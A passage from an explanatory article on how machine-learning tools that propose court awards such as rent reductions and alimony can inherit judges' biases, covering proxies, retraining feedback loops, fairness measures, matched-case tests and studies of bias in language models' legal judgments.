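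All these checks need recent decisions. In the human rights data, zero awards rose from 22% to 33%, which would have made ranges based on the older cases unreliable even if they had been correct at first. A change in the law can have the same effect immediately, and the developer then has to recalculate the ranges from new decisions.

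## How bias in past rulings passes into a model

A model that closely matches judges' past awards also reproduces any systematic unfairness in them, a problem known as *label bias*. *How to be fair?* (2024) defines it as treating people from different groups differently solely because of their group.

### How a model learns a group effect

A past award can be written as the sum of three parts:

judge's cut = what the relevant facts justify + group effect + chance

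Suppose that every tenant in a set of rulings lost 60% of their income, which justifies a 30% rent cut. On average, the judges gave tenants with a lawyer 30% but, for no good reason, gave tenants without one only 25%. Individual awards also varied by chance by a few points in either direction.

Training fits the model's figures as closely as possible to the awards overall. Chance raises some awards and lowers others, so with enough rulings it averages out. The group effect does not average out, because it always lowers the award. The model will therefore propose 25% for a tenant without a lawyer, and more rulings will only make its estimate of the 5-point penalty more precise. A fairer model that proposed 30% for everyone would do worse in an ordinary test, because its figure would be about 5 points above the judges' for each unrepresented tenant.

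According to *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), biased decisions typically produce a biased model when developers train it to predict the decisions themselves. The developer of a bail tool can avoid this by training it to predict whether a defendant will return to court, which court records later show. But no later event shows what a rent cut should have been, so a model for rent cuts has to learn from the amounts judges set.

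### Why deleting the group variable may not help

Leaving out the feature that records who had a lawyer fails to remove the bias if another permitted feature, called a *proxy*, carries the same information. Suppose that half of the tenants have low rents, and that 80% of them have no lawyer, compared with 20% of the tenants with high rents. The model will then propose smaller cuts for low-rent tenants, although no judge cared about the rent level.

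Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the formula for the size of this effect in a linear model:

Δ = β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

Here *s* is the deleted variable (1 for a tenant without a lawyer, 0 for one with a lawyer), *β* is the penalty the judges applied, −5 points, and *x* is the remaining feature (1 for a low rent, 0 for a high one). The covariance, Cov(x, s), measures how much *x* and *s* vary together, and the variance, Var(x), measures how much *x* varies. Δ is the error in the weight that the model gives to *x*. When *x* has only two values, the fraction Cov(x, s)/Var(x) equals the share of low-rent tenants without a lawyer minus the share of high-rent tenants without one, here 80% − 20% = 0.6. So Δ is −5 × 0.6 = −3 points, and the model makes the rent reduction 3 points smaller when the rent is low.

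| Tenant | Share of all tenants | Judges' average cut | Model's figure after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rent, no lawyer | 40% | 25% | 26% |
| Low rent, lawyer | 10% | 30% | 26% |
| High rent, no lawyer | 10% | 25% | 29% |
| High rent, lawyer | 40% | 30% | 29% |

Deletion narrows the average gap between tenants with and without a lawyer from 5 points to 1.8. But low-rent tenants who had a lawyer now get 4 points less than the judges gave them. The average over all tenants is still 27.5%, so deletion has only redistributed the penalty.

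More features make deletion less effective. In a linear model, the gap that remains is the original gap multiplied by the share of the variation in *s* that the other features explain. Rent level alone explains 36% of the variation in who has a lawyer, so 1.8 points of the original 5-point gap remain. If the postcode, type of business and length of the pleadings raised this share to 90%, 4.5 points would remain. This fits *Fairway* (2020), which deleted columns such as race and sex from five datasets and found almost no change in its measures of bias.

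Žliobaitė argues that deleting a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, is likely to amplify discrimination. In her invented example, immigrants earn 500 less than natives with the same education. Without ethnicity, the model overestimates the value of each year of education, at 128 instead of 100. This penalizes immigrants, who have less education on average, but the unjustified gap between the average native and the average immigrant falls from 500 to about 73. "Amplify" is therefore too strong, at least for this example. The more serious harm is to natives with little education, since one with a single year of schooling would get 730 instead of 1,100.

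Her remedy is to keep the group variable during training and then replace its term with the same constant for everyone. In the rent example, the model would first estimate that having a lawyer added 5 percentage points to the rent cut, and would then propose equal cuts for tenants with and without one. Someone still has to choose the constant, and no statistical test can show which one is right. The proposed cut would be 30% if the awards to represented tenants were right, 25% if the others were right, and 27.5% under the weighted average that Žliobaitė suggests. Landlords would lose more rent under the higher figures. The method also requires developers to collect the sensitive information that lawyers often want them to leave out.

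It also assumes that the whole 5-point gap is unfair. Perhaps tenants without a lawyer did less to limit their losses, and the data don't record those efforts. Part of the gap would then be justified, and removing all of it would overcompensate them. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) warns that label bias and the omission of a relevant fact often cause problems that can't be told apart in practice.

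Leaving out a proxy as well can sometimes help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which a model trained on a biased label predicts the true outcome better with fewer features. If rent level does not affect the right percentage, a developer can drop it along with representation, and the model will give 27.5% for all four groups. But the monthly rent was one of the three most influential features in the A.I.A.Co. forest, so dropping it would probably increase the error against the judges' answers.

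A team that invents its cases can do better by deciding at random which tenants have a lawyer, so that no other feature is a proxy for representation. It can also send the same case to two groups of judges, changing only whether the tenant has a lawyer, and directly measure how representation affects the rulings.

### The French alimony study

French courts can order one spouse to pay the other a sum to reduce the difference in living standards that a divorce causes. The Civil Code lists criteria such as the length of the marriage and the spouses' ages, health and pensions, but gives no formula. In 2020 Fabrice Muhlenbach, Long Nguyen Phuoc and Isabelle Sayn looked for factors outside the law that affected these awards. Their study, *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony*, used 5,453 divorce decisions from 2013, which earlier researchers had read and entered in a database.

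Alimony was at issue in 3,203 of the decisions, and the courts granted it in 2,678, or 84%. The researchers excluded 280 cases with monthly payments, along with other unusable cases, leaving 1,524 in which the spouses had agreed on a sum and 1,257 in which they had not. Judges approved the agreed sum more than 99% of the time, so only the contested cases show how judges choose an amount.

The model uses a random forest to predict whether the court will grant alimony (1) or not (0) and a regression to predict the amount, then multiplies the two results. This lets it predict an award of zero, which a regression alone almost never does.

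The most important feature in the first step was the seat of the court, with a score of 107.1, followed by the lump sum requested (33.7), the husband's salary (30.5) and the wife's salary (26.1). The score reflects how often the trees split on a feature and how many cases those splits affect. The researchers were surprised by the court's importance, because the law should be the same throughout France.

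The score probably exaggerates how much courts differ. This kind of score tends to be too high for features with dozens of possible values, because they give a tree many ways to divide the cases. Couples in one district may also be richer or have been married longer than couples in another. To show unequal treatment, researchers would have to compare similar couples in different courts.

The researchers then removed the court from the inputs and trained the forest on the other 14 features. They reported an accuracy of 99.89%, or about one mistake in 900 cases, and concluded that the model did not need the court. But those features included the lump sum requested and the types of lump sum each spouse requested or offered. In agreed cases, these are almost enough to identify the result. They are also informative in contested cases, since a judge has to stay within the parties' claims, and a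 spouse who offers a sum has accepted that something is due.

But the spouses' proposals probably don't explain all of the accuracy. If one spouse asks for money and the other offers nothing, the request doesn't indicate who will win. The courts refused alimony in 525 cases, presumably almost all of them contested, and the forest would have had to identify nearly every refusal it was given to be that accurate. The researchers don't describe a separate set of test cases, so the most likely explanation for the rest of the accuracy is that they tested the forest on cases it was trained on, where a random forest can be almost perfect. A test on new, contested cases without the spouses' proposals would show how much the forest had learned.

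High accuracy also doesn't show that removing the court as a feature removed its influence on the predictions. One of the remaining features was the temporary support that a judge sets earlier in the divorce. If a court is generous with both temporary and final support, the temporary payment is a proxy for the court. Lawyers who know the local judges may also adjust their requests to what those judges usually grant.

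The regression in the second step explains 66% of the variation in amounts, so the paper's claim that the spouses' proposals explain the award "almost perfectly" is too strong. The regression starts from a constant of €8,403, adds €0.33 for each euro requested as a lump sum and €0.79 for each euro offered, and subtracts €7.86 for each euro of the wife's monthly salary. If a wife who earns €1,500 a month asks for €60,000 and her husband offers €20,000, the predicted award is about €32,200.

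The wife's salary is the only one of the usual legal criteria in the regression. The researchers suggest that the others matter earlier, when the spouses and their lawyers decide what to ask for. A wife who receives poor advice and asks for too little may therefore get a low award, even from a judge who treats everyone alike. A model trained on such awards will propose low amounts for others like her.

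The best version of the full model had a median error of €3,433 and an average error of €15,950, almost half the average award of €33,654. Its predictions averaged €24,142, 28% below the average award. The shortfall arises because this version predicts the median award for each kind of case, and a few very large awards pull the average far above the median. If judges followed its figures, spouses who receive alimony would lose money overall, even if every past award had been fair.

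### Evidence of unequal civil awards

Most research on unequal treatment in court concerns criminal cases. For civil disputes, some of the strongest evidence is about legal representation. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* (Cassidy and Currie, 2022) studies a New York City program that gives poor tenants facing eviction a free lawyer. The city introduced the program in a few postcodes at a time, which made it possible to compare outcomes within the same postcode as access to lawyers increased. Simply comparing tenants with and without lawyers would have been misleading, because those who find a lawyer may have stronger or weaker cases than the rest.

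Princeton University (2022), which used 727,703 cases from 2016 to 2019, reports that tenants who gained a lawyer were 62% less likely to have a judgment for possession against them, and that monetary judgments fell by 85%. The effects were largest in poorer areas. These tenants were defending themselves, often against claims for unpaid rent, rather than asking for a rent reduction, so the percentages don't apply to reductions. They do show that a lawyer can greatly change the amount of a judgment.

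A judge who decides correctly on the evidence could still order tenants without a lawyer to pay more than tenants with one, because lawyers find defences and attend hearings that a tenant might miss. A model trained on those judgments would learn the difference whether or not the judges were biased.

*The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (LaFree and Rack, 1996) compared small claims from 1990 and 1991 in Albuquerque, New Mexico, by participants' ethnicity and sex. About a fifth were landlord-tenant disputes other than evictions. The table shows the average share of the claim that claimants received. "Anglo" means non-Hispanic white, and most of the minority claimants were Hispanic.

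| Claimant | In court | In mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Anglo women | 60.1% | 68.9% |
| Minority men | 55.3% | 39.8% |
| Minority women | 65.3% | 45.8% |

LaFree and Rack then controlled for the kind of case, the size of the claim, whether each side had a lawyer, and similar facts. In court, the gap between Anglo and minority men shrank from about 18 points to 8, a gap that could be due to chance. In mediation, a gap of about 20 points remained. Minority claimants were clearly at a disadvantage only when at least one of the two mediators was Anglo. With two minority mediators, Anglo claimants received about 61% of the claim and minority claimants about 50%, a difference that could be due to chance.

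The court results also show how a proxy can arise. Other things being equal, claimants with a lawyer received 28 percentage points more of the claim, and defendants with a lawyer paid 13 percentage points less. Minority men were less likely than Anglo men to have a lawyer when sued. A model that included representation but not ethnicity would therefore still predict higher average payments for minority male defendants. Legal representation helps to explain the ethnic gap statistically, but that doesn't make the gap fair.

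The study is old, covers one city, and includes only 27 minority men and 21 minority women as claimants in mediation. Its results are still a reason for caution about training a model on settlements to make up for what judgments leave out, because confidential agreements could contain more bias than court awards, and fewer people can check them.

The amount can also depend on which judge hears the case. Cahuc, Carcillo and colleagues (2020), in *Judge Bias in Labor Courts and Firm Performance*, analyzed about 150,000 French appeal rulings on dismissals from 2006 to 2016. They compared presiding judges who sat in the same chamber of the same court in the same year, where cases were assigned almost at random. For each ruling, they measured how far the judge's average in other cases was above or below the chamber's average. Going from the tenth of judges most favourable to employers to the tenth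 most favourable to workers raised the expected award by about two months' salary, or 20% of the average compensation.

A model that isn't told who the judge is can even out differences of this kind. But in a column for VoxEU, the researchers point out that all judges may be biased, in which case moving everyone to the average would not remove the bias. If every judge takes 5 points off for unrepresented tenants, the average award to those tenants is also 5 points too low.

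### What happens when a model is retrained

Developers have to retrain a model to keep up with new decisions. Once judges use its proposals, however, some of those decisions will partly reflect the model's own figures. Suppose that judges give a proposal 80% of the weight and their own view 20%:

award = 0.8 × proposal + 0.2 × judge's own figure

The old model proposes an award of 25% for a tenant without a lawyer, although 30% would be fair. Judges are no longer biased and would choose 30% on their own, but they give the model's proposal a weight of 80%, so they award 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 30 = 26%. A model retrained on these awards proposes 26%, which leads to awards of 26.8%. The bias shrinks only gradually, from 5 points to 4 and then to 3.2, even though the judges who caused it have changed their minds or left.

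*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a general version of this. When the model determines a fixed share of each outcome, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining error by that share. If the share is 80%, the 5-point bias takes eleven rounds to fall below half a point. If it is 100%, the bias never falls, because the judges' own views have no effect on the outcomes.

The bias lasts much longer if the developer keeps the old rulings, as many would when data are scarce. The last column of this table shows the results of Hardt's method on a collection that starts with 500 rulings and grows by 100 in each round.

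| Rounds of retraining | Bias if only the newest awards are used | Bias if all awards are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

Even in the better case, retraining only moves the model towards what judges think independently. If they would still take off 5 points because a party has no lawyer, the model will stay at 25% however often the developer retrains it.

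Hardt also shows how to recover the judges' independent view from three successive models. In the example, the models' figures are 25%, 26% and 26.8%. The second increase is 0.8 times the first, so the weight on the proposal is 80%. The judges' own figure is then (26 − 0.8 × 25) / 0.2, or 30%. This works only if nothing else changes between the rounds, and dividing by 0.2 makes any error in the numerator five times as large. A court could get the same information more reliably by having judges write down a figure before they see the proposal. It could then let the developer train only on those figures.

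The loop also makes awards more alike. If judges' own figures for the same case ranged from 20% to 40%, a proposal of 25% with the same weights would narrow their awards to between 24% and 28%. The model's measured error would fall sharply, although the judges disagreed as much as before. If a developer then used these awards to recalculate the ranges around the proposals, the ranges would be too narrow to show that disagreement.

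*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) studies this problem in house prices. The property website Zillow shows an estimated value for each home, and later sales become training data for new estimates. Malik and Manzoor found that raising an estimate by $10,000 raised the expected sale price by $1,500, a weight of 15%. If judges gave a rent proposal the same weight, a 5-point bias would fall to 0.75 points after retraining once on new awards alone.

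But the weight may grow over time. In Malik and Manzoor's mathematical model, sellers follow the estimates more closely when the displayed range is narrow, which brings sale prices closer to the estimates and narrows the range further. If nobody intervenes, sale prices in the model eventually match the estimates and no longer reflect what buyers would otherwise have paid. The Zillow data support the model's assumptions but don't show that the market has reached that point. A judge has to give reasons and hear both sides, which should limit how far such a process could go in court.

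### Whether the model is worse than the judges

Judges are biased even without a model. If they would go on giving unrepresented tenants 25%, a model that proposes 25% doesn't make those tenants worse off on average. It harms them when judges would otherwise have become less biased, or when it spreads one court's habits to places that didn't share them. It can also help by making awards depend less on which judge hears the case.

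A model can also make bias visible. Manchanda and colleagues studied Texas bail decisions and found that magistrates often disagreed about similar cases. They also measured which features mattered for predicting each magistrate's decisions. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important features for 12 of the 21 magistrates. This doesn't prove that those magistrates discriminated, because race may be a proxy for facts missing from the database. But a court could use this result to decide whose decisions to examine first, which would be hard to work out by reading thousands of files.

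The same analysis of rent cuts would need data on who had a lawyer, and on ethnicity or nationality if those are a concern. If developers delete these data, they can't detect a 5-point penalty, and the model may still reproduce most of it through the remaining features. If they keep the data for training and checking, they can estimate the penalty and correct later proposals, provided that someone with legal authority decides that the difference is unjustified.

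## Testing whether proposed adjustments are fair to both parties

Developers who keep data on the parties can check whether a tool treats them equally. They first have to decide which groups to compare and what equal treatment means when the result is an amount of money.

### Which groups to compare

Every rent dispute has both a landlord and a tenant, so cases can't be divided into a landlord group and a tenant group. If the proposed rent cut is too large, the tenant gains what the landlord loses. Cases can be grouped by other characteristics, such as the size of a firm, whether a party has a lawyer, and the court district. Where the parties are individuals, the comparison should include the groups that discrimination law protects, for example by sex or ethnic origin.

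Fairness tests need to vary the characteristics of both parties. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models judged whether the storyteller was to blame in everyday disputes. Making the other party a woman multiplied the odds of a verdict against the storyteller by 2.7 to 9.2. The odds fell when the storyteller was a woman, but this effect was weaker. A test that changed only the storyteller's gender would have missed the larger part of the bias.

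Some differences between groups in the proposed adjustments are legitimate. Dutch courts may consider the size and finances of landlord and tenant when they divide a loss, but no court should give a tenant a smaller rent reduction for lacking a lawyer. Someone with legal knowledge therefore has to decide before testing which characteristics may affect the adjustment. Comparing proposals can't reveal the unfairness that arises when only one side can afford the tool.

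### Measures for a proposed amount

Four measures are useful for a numerical proposal. In the formulas, *p* is the proposed cut, *y* is the judge's cut, and *n* is the number of cases in the group.

| Measure | Formula | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | Σ(p − y) / n | Whether proposals for the group are too high or too low |
| Average absolute error | Σ\|p − y\| / n | How far off they are, in either direction |
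| Equal average proposals | Σp / n is the same in every group | Whether the groups get the same cut on average |
| Calibration within groups | Where p = v, the average of y is v | Whether a proposal of, say, 20% means the same in each group |

Suppose a model has proposed rent cuts for four independent shops and four branches of retail chains. A positive error favours the tenant.

| Tenant | Proposal | Judge's cut | Signed error (points) |
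|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | 40% | 45% | −5 |
| Shop B | 40% | 35% | +5 |
| Shop C | 20% | 25% | −5 |
| Shop D | 20% | 15% | +5 |
| Chain E | 20% | 30% | −10 |
| Chain F | 20% | 10% | +10 |
| Chain G | 10% | 20% | −10 |
| Chain H | 10% | 0% | +10 |

The measures give different verdicts on this model:

| Measure | Shops | Chains | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | 0 points | 0 points | Yes |
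| Average absolute error | 5 points | 10 points | No |
| Average proposal | 30% | 15% | No |
| Judges' average where the model proposed 40% | 40% | – | Calibrated |
| Judges' average where the model proposed 20% | 20% | 20% | Calibrated |
| Judges' average where the model proposed 10% | – | 10% | Calibrated |

No model can satisfy both calibration and equal average proposals here. A model calibrated within each group must match the judges' average cut for that group, which is 30% for the shops and 15% for the chains. To give both groups an average of 22.5%, the developer would have to lower the shops' proposals by 7.5 points on average and raise the chains' by the same amount, producing average signed errors of −7.5 and +7.5 points. The same conflict arises whenever judges gave two groups different average cuts. If the shops lost more income, they should get larger cuts, and equal averages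 would be the wrong aim.

Equal averages can also hide large differences. If every shop gets 20%, while half the chains get nothing and the other half get 40%, both groups average 20%. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) uses a stricter condition, *statistical parity*, which requires the same share of each group to receive at least 10%, at least 20%, and so on for every possible figure.

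Absolute error can also hide bias because it ignores the direction of the error. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that predicts prison sentences of 100 months for men and 200 for women, when judges gave both 150. The absolute error is 50 months for each sex, so the model looks fair, but the signed errors of −50 for men and +50 for women show that it predicts sentences that are too short for men and too long for women.

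The average signed error across all the cases shows whether a tool favours landlords or tenants overall. The fixed guess of a 15% cut for the A.I.A.Co. cases, for example, would have favoured landlords by about 3 percentage points, because the judges' average cut was probably near 18%. Testers should repeat the calculation in euros, because a 5-point error is €2,500 on a monthly rent of €50,000 but €25 on a rent of €500.

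### Why a biased model can pass

Signed error, absolute error and calibration all compare the proposal with what a judge decided. Suppose judges gave a 30% adjustment to tenants with a lawyer and 25% to equally deserving tenants without one. A model that copied those decisions would have no signed error in either group and perfect calibration. It would pass a test based on these measures, while a fair model that proposed 30% for everyone would be flagged.

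*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a company that trains a model to predict job applicants' future performance reviews, then checks the model's fairness against a held-out set of the same reviews. If managers wrote biased reviews, an unfair model can pass. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the *biased ruler effect*. It tested the effect on images with known correct labels by corrupting some of those labels. A standard accuracy measure, calculated against the corrupted labels, got the size of the real gap between groups wrong in every dataset. Sometimes it overstated the gap, so a developer who closed the measured gap could have made the real one worse. Courts cannot make the same check because they have no set of awards known to be correct.

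Equal average proposals is the only one of the four measures that does not depend on the labels, a property that *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes for its yes-or-no equivalent. Testers using it would therefore see the difference between 30% and 25%, but they would see the same difference if unrepresented tenants had simply lost less income. To tell these situations apart, they need cases that differ only in whether the tenant is represented.

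### Testing with matched cases

A matched-case test creates such cases on purpose. For legal representation it could work like this:

1. Write a set of rent disputes, each in two versions that are identical except that the tenant has a lawyer in one and not in the other.
2. Send each version to several judges chosen at random, so that no judge gets both versions of the same dispute.
3. Run the model on both versions.
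4. For each dispute, subtract the average figure with a lawyer from the average figure without one. Average the results over all disputes, separately for the judges and the model.

If the gap is −5 points for both the judges and the model, the model has probably learned the judges' bias. If it is −5 for the judges and 0 for the model, the model doesn't react to legal representation directly, but it may still react to a proxy. For example, a model that has no input for representation will always give the two versions the same figure, even if it penalises low-rent tenants because few of them had lawyers.

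To catch this, testers can send judges a third version that doesn't mention representation, and use the average of those judges' answers as the reference for the error measures. If judges who aren't told who has a lawyer give low-rent tenants 30% and the model proposes 26%, testers can see the 4-point error. They can't use past rulings as the reference, because the judges in those cases knew who had a lawyer.

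Each version needs several judges because a single pair of answers can't separate the effect of the lawyer from the habits of two people. The number depends on how much judges disagree. Suppose their figures for the same version have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the testers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of answers needed for each version is:

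n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 5² ≈ 141

Forty-seven disputes with three judges for each version would be enough. That is 282 answers, about half as many as the A.I.A.Co. panel supplied. Detecting a 2-point gap would take more than six times as many.

The Italian method suits this test well because a program writes the documents and can change one line in each. The existing documents already vary whether the landlord is an individual or an organisation, and the program drew most of the other facts separately. Comparing the panel's average answers for the two kinds of landlord would therefore give a first estimate of how much that fact matters, but Parton and colleagues report only overall errors.

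Judges who suspect that a study using invented cases is about bias may answer more carefully than they would in court. Telling them that the tenant has no lawyer also doesn't reproduce the effects of having none, such as a weak claim or a missed deadline. The test measures only how judges react to that fact, which may be the smaller part of the disadvantage.

The medical study *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) offers useful rules for running such a test on a language model. It tested four open-weight models on six written cases and found no difference that remained significant after statistical correction. The one apparent pattern came from a single name, which is a good reason to use several names for each group. The study also recommends reporting how much a model's answers vary when the input stays the same, and the smallest effect the test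 could have detected, since without the latter a finding of no bias may only mean that the test was too small.

### What attribute swaps have found in language models

A general-purpose language model can propose an amount without training on rent cases, so parties and judges may use one instead of a specialised tool. Several recent studies have tested such models by changing one party's characteristics.

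*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) contains the test closest to a contract dispute. Liu gave five models an employment discrimination claim and changed only the prestige of the company. Average awards against the prestigious company were 1.6 to 3.1 times as high as those against the less prestigious one. ChatGPT 5 Thinking's average rose from $13.9 million to $21.8 million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $24.3 million to $74.5 million. Liu's benchmark for human decisions is a ratio of three, so most of the models did better. But Gemini's individual awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and the test used only one case, with ten runs per version. The models may also have assumed that the prestigious company was richer, which can be relevant where damages are meant to punish.

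In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four models to divide parenting time after a divorce under Czech law. One parent had a problem such as heavy drinking, debt or violence, and the models stated that parent's share of the time. The researchers tested nine problems, assigned each to either parent, and ran every combination 20 times. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other.

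Eve had taken parental leave and earned less than Adam, so the two differed in more than their names. The neutral version has the same differences, so subtracting its gap gives a better estimate of the names' effect. The figures are percentage points of parenting time, averaged over all nine problems.

| Model | Eve's share minus Adam's | Parent2's share minus Parent1's | Effect of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
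| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-5 nano | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Llama's apparent preference for Eve disappears. When the parent had been violent towards the other, Claude's average was 68% for Eve, compared with 27% for Adam and 30% for Parent2. Claude's figure for Eve may also be misleading, because 68% is close to 70%, the share left for the other parent after a 30% award, so some answers recorded as Eve's share may have been Adam's. Harašta and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and did no significance tests. Anyone who repeats the study should check the written answers as well as the extracted numbers.

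The largest test concerns criminal sentences. Hu and colleagues took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed 65 characteristics of the defendants, victims, lawyers, judges and proceedings, which produced 177,100 versions of the facts. They asked 16 models to sentence the defendants. With randomness set to the minimum, changing a characteristic that should not matter altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average. Fourteen of 15 models showed more significant biases than chance would explain. Many of these biases matched known patterns in real courts, such as shorter sentences for women and longer ones for people registered as rural residents.

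Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately were also more biased, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' habits. Random variation may also explain part of this relationship, since models whose answers varied more showed fewer significant biases, probably because the variation hid them. None of the models was accurate (the average error was about 65 months), and most were small or medium-sized and did not use step-by-step reasoning.

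Two experiments gave models and real judges the same documents. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat or an unrepentant Serb. When precedent supported the conviction, 40% of the judges given the remorseful defendant upheld it, as did all of those given the unrepentant one. GPT-4o upheld it in 100% of runs with the remorseful defendant and 96% with the unrepentant one. Each group of judges was very small, but the difference is large.

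In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave GPT-5 eight versions of a car accident claim that 61 federal judges had decided, running each version 25 times. The versions varied which party was more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. This time neither the judges nor the model favoured the more sympathetic party.

These results are compatible with the others. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were given legal texts and had to choose between two outcomes, while Liu and the Czech researchers asked for a number with few rules to determine it. Irrelevant details have more room to affect an open amount, such as a rent cut. Newer models may behave differently, so a court would have to test the model it intends to use.

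### Correcting a gap

If a matched-case test finds that the rent reductions proposed for unrepresented tenants are 5 percentage points too small, the simplest correction is to add 5 points to each. For the hypothetical tenant in Bari, who owes €50,400 in rent for nine months, this would cost the landlord €2,520, although he did nothing to cause the bias. In lending, by contrast, the bank that uses a biased model bears the cost of correcting it.

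The size of the correction is also uncertain. In the test with 282 answers, a measured gap of 5 points has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the right correction for the Bari tenant could be anywhere from about €760 to €4,280. A landlord could reasonably object to paying the middle figure on that evidence, and a tenant could object to waiting for more evidence.

Other methods build a fairness condition into training. Agarwal and colleagues give an algorithm that minimises the model's error while keeping the groups' proposals within a chosen distance of statistical parity. The developer can vary that distance and see how much accuracy the model loses as it shrinks. In the table of shops and chains, giving both groups the same average proposal would raise the overall absolute error from 7.5 to 8.75 points.

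They also give an algorithm for *bounded group loss*, a condition from earlier research that sets a maximum average error for every group. This is useful when a model works badly for a minority of cases, but the algorithm can't always keep error below the maximum. If chains E and F look identical to the model, and so do G and H, no proposal can bring the chains' average error below 10 points. The developer then needs another feature that distinguishes them, or more data. Bounded group loss doesn't correct label bias, because it measures error against the judges' past figures.

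A developer can also adjust a model's output without changing the model. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) describes one such method, which requires the user to state each party's demographic group for every proposal. A tenant may not want to disclose his ethnic origin to get a rent estimate, and a rule that openly gives different figures to different ethnic groups could itself be unlawful.

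*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) compared corrections in a simulation of bank lending where the recorded outcomes were a biased measure of the true ones. Only two corrections worked, leaving out the group variable and adjusting the decisions afterwards to equalise acceptance rates. The methods that relied on the recorded outcomes failed because those outcomes were biased. Leaving out the variable is easier, but real rent data contain proxies for it that can undo the correction. Equalising the proposals avoids this problem but also removes differences that the facts justify. For rents, a correction based on matched cases takes more work but is better founded, because it removes only the part of the gap that judges produced when the facts were identical.

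### Consistency or the individual case

A tool that always proposed a 15% adjustment would pass every matched-case test because it would treat all tenants alike, even if some had lost everything and others almost nothing. Treating like cases alike is therefore only part of fairness, and lawyers disagree about how much it should count relative to the circumstances of each case.

The car accident experiment shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. The judges had to decide which state's law governed the damages of a badly injured passenger. She would receive $750,000 under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped the award at $250,000. Some versions used a strict rule that required the law of the state where the accident happened. Others used a looser standard that called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the designers took to be the state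 where both people lived. GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, and the judges did so in 52% of cases.

Posner and Saran doubt that this result shows the machine is clearly better than the judges. The judges applied the cap in only 31% of cases, although the expected answer required it in 46%. Some may have thought it unjust to deny a seriously injured woman most of her compensation. The "most significant relationship" test also allows several answers, since it lists the place of injury and other connections as well as the parties' home. One judge chose Kansas law because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment all took place there. If the law permits that reasoning, some of the judges' apparent errors were legitimate uses of discretion.

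Equitable assessment leaves even more discretion than that test. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found a similar contrast when people and language models judged ways to divide resources. Both ranked the principles of fairness in the same order, but the models applied them more strictly. The study concludes that a model with one strict rule may be easy to audit but "does not represent a population that disagrees".

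According to *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony*, French judges value their own assessment and regard scales as optional, though they use them. Many see tools based on large numbers of rulings as a threat to their freedom, partly because such tools could profile individual judges. But those who manage a court care more about producing comparable decisions for comparable couples. Parton and colleagues expect their tool to make rulings more uniform, but they also want judges to depart from it when circumstances or social changes call for a different figure, since a model trained on earlier decisions can't account for these.

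Consistency between judges and attention to individual circumstances conflict less than this debate suggests. When two judges order different rent cuts on identical facts, the tenant's result depends on which judge he gets, and using a common figure would not reduce attention to his circumstances. A judge who departs from the proposal because of a fact the model didn't have, however, is responding to the individual case, as Canadian judges did for the employee whose employer had lured him from a senior job. German law requires judges to consider such facts, and a tool that discouraged them from doing so would make the outcome less fair.

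A court could test whether a judge's departure from the proposed adjustment reflects the case or the judge. It would ask judges which fact led them to depart, then send the case to other judges with and without that fact. If the fact moves their figures in the same direction, it matters and the developer should add it to the model. If their figures don't move, the departure probably reflects the judge more than the case.

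## Explaining a proposed figure to judges and parties

A judge who wants to correct a proposed rent cut needs to know which facts the model has already counted. For example, the shoe wholesaler in Pesaro received no income support. If the model increased the cut for that reason and the judge increases it again, the landlord loses rent twice for the same fact. The A.I.A.Co. forest doesn't show what it has counted, because its figure is the average of 100 decision trees. Parton and colleagues consider this unacceptable in real disputes, so they added two kinds of explanation. SHAP divides a figure into a contribution from each feature. A counterfactual explanation shows how the figure would change if a given fact were different.

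### How SHAP divides a figure

SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the gain is the difference between the model's figure for one case and its average figure over all cases.

Suppose a model knows only a tenant's loss of income and whether the tenant received support. It proposes a cut of half the loss, and halves that cut if the tenant received support. Four kinds of tenant are equally common.

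| Loss of income | Support | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 40% |
| 80% | Yes | 20% |
| 16% | No | 8% |
| 16% | Yes | 4% |

The Pesaro wholesaler lost 80% and had no support, so this model's proposed figure is 40%. The following steps calculate how much each fact contributes to that figure.

1. Before any fact is known, the best description of the figure is the average of all four, 18%. This is the starting value.
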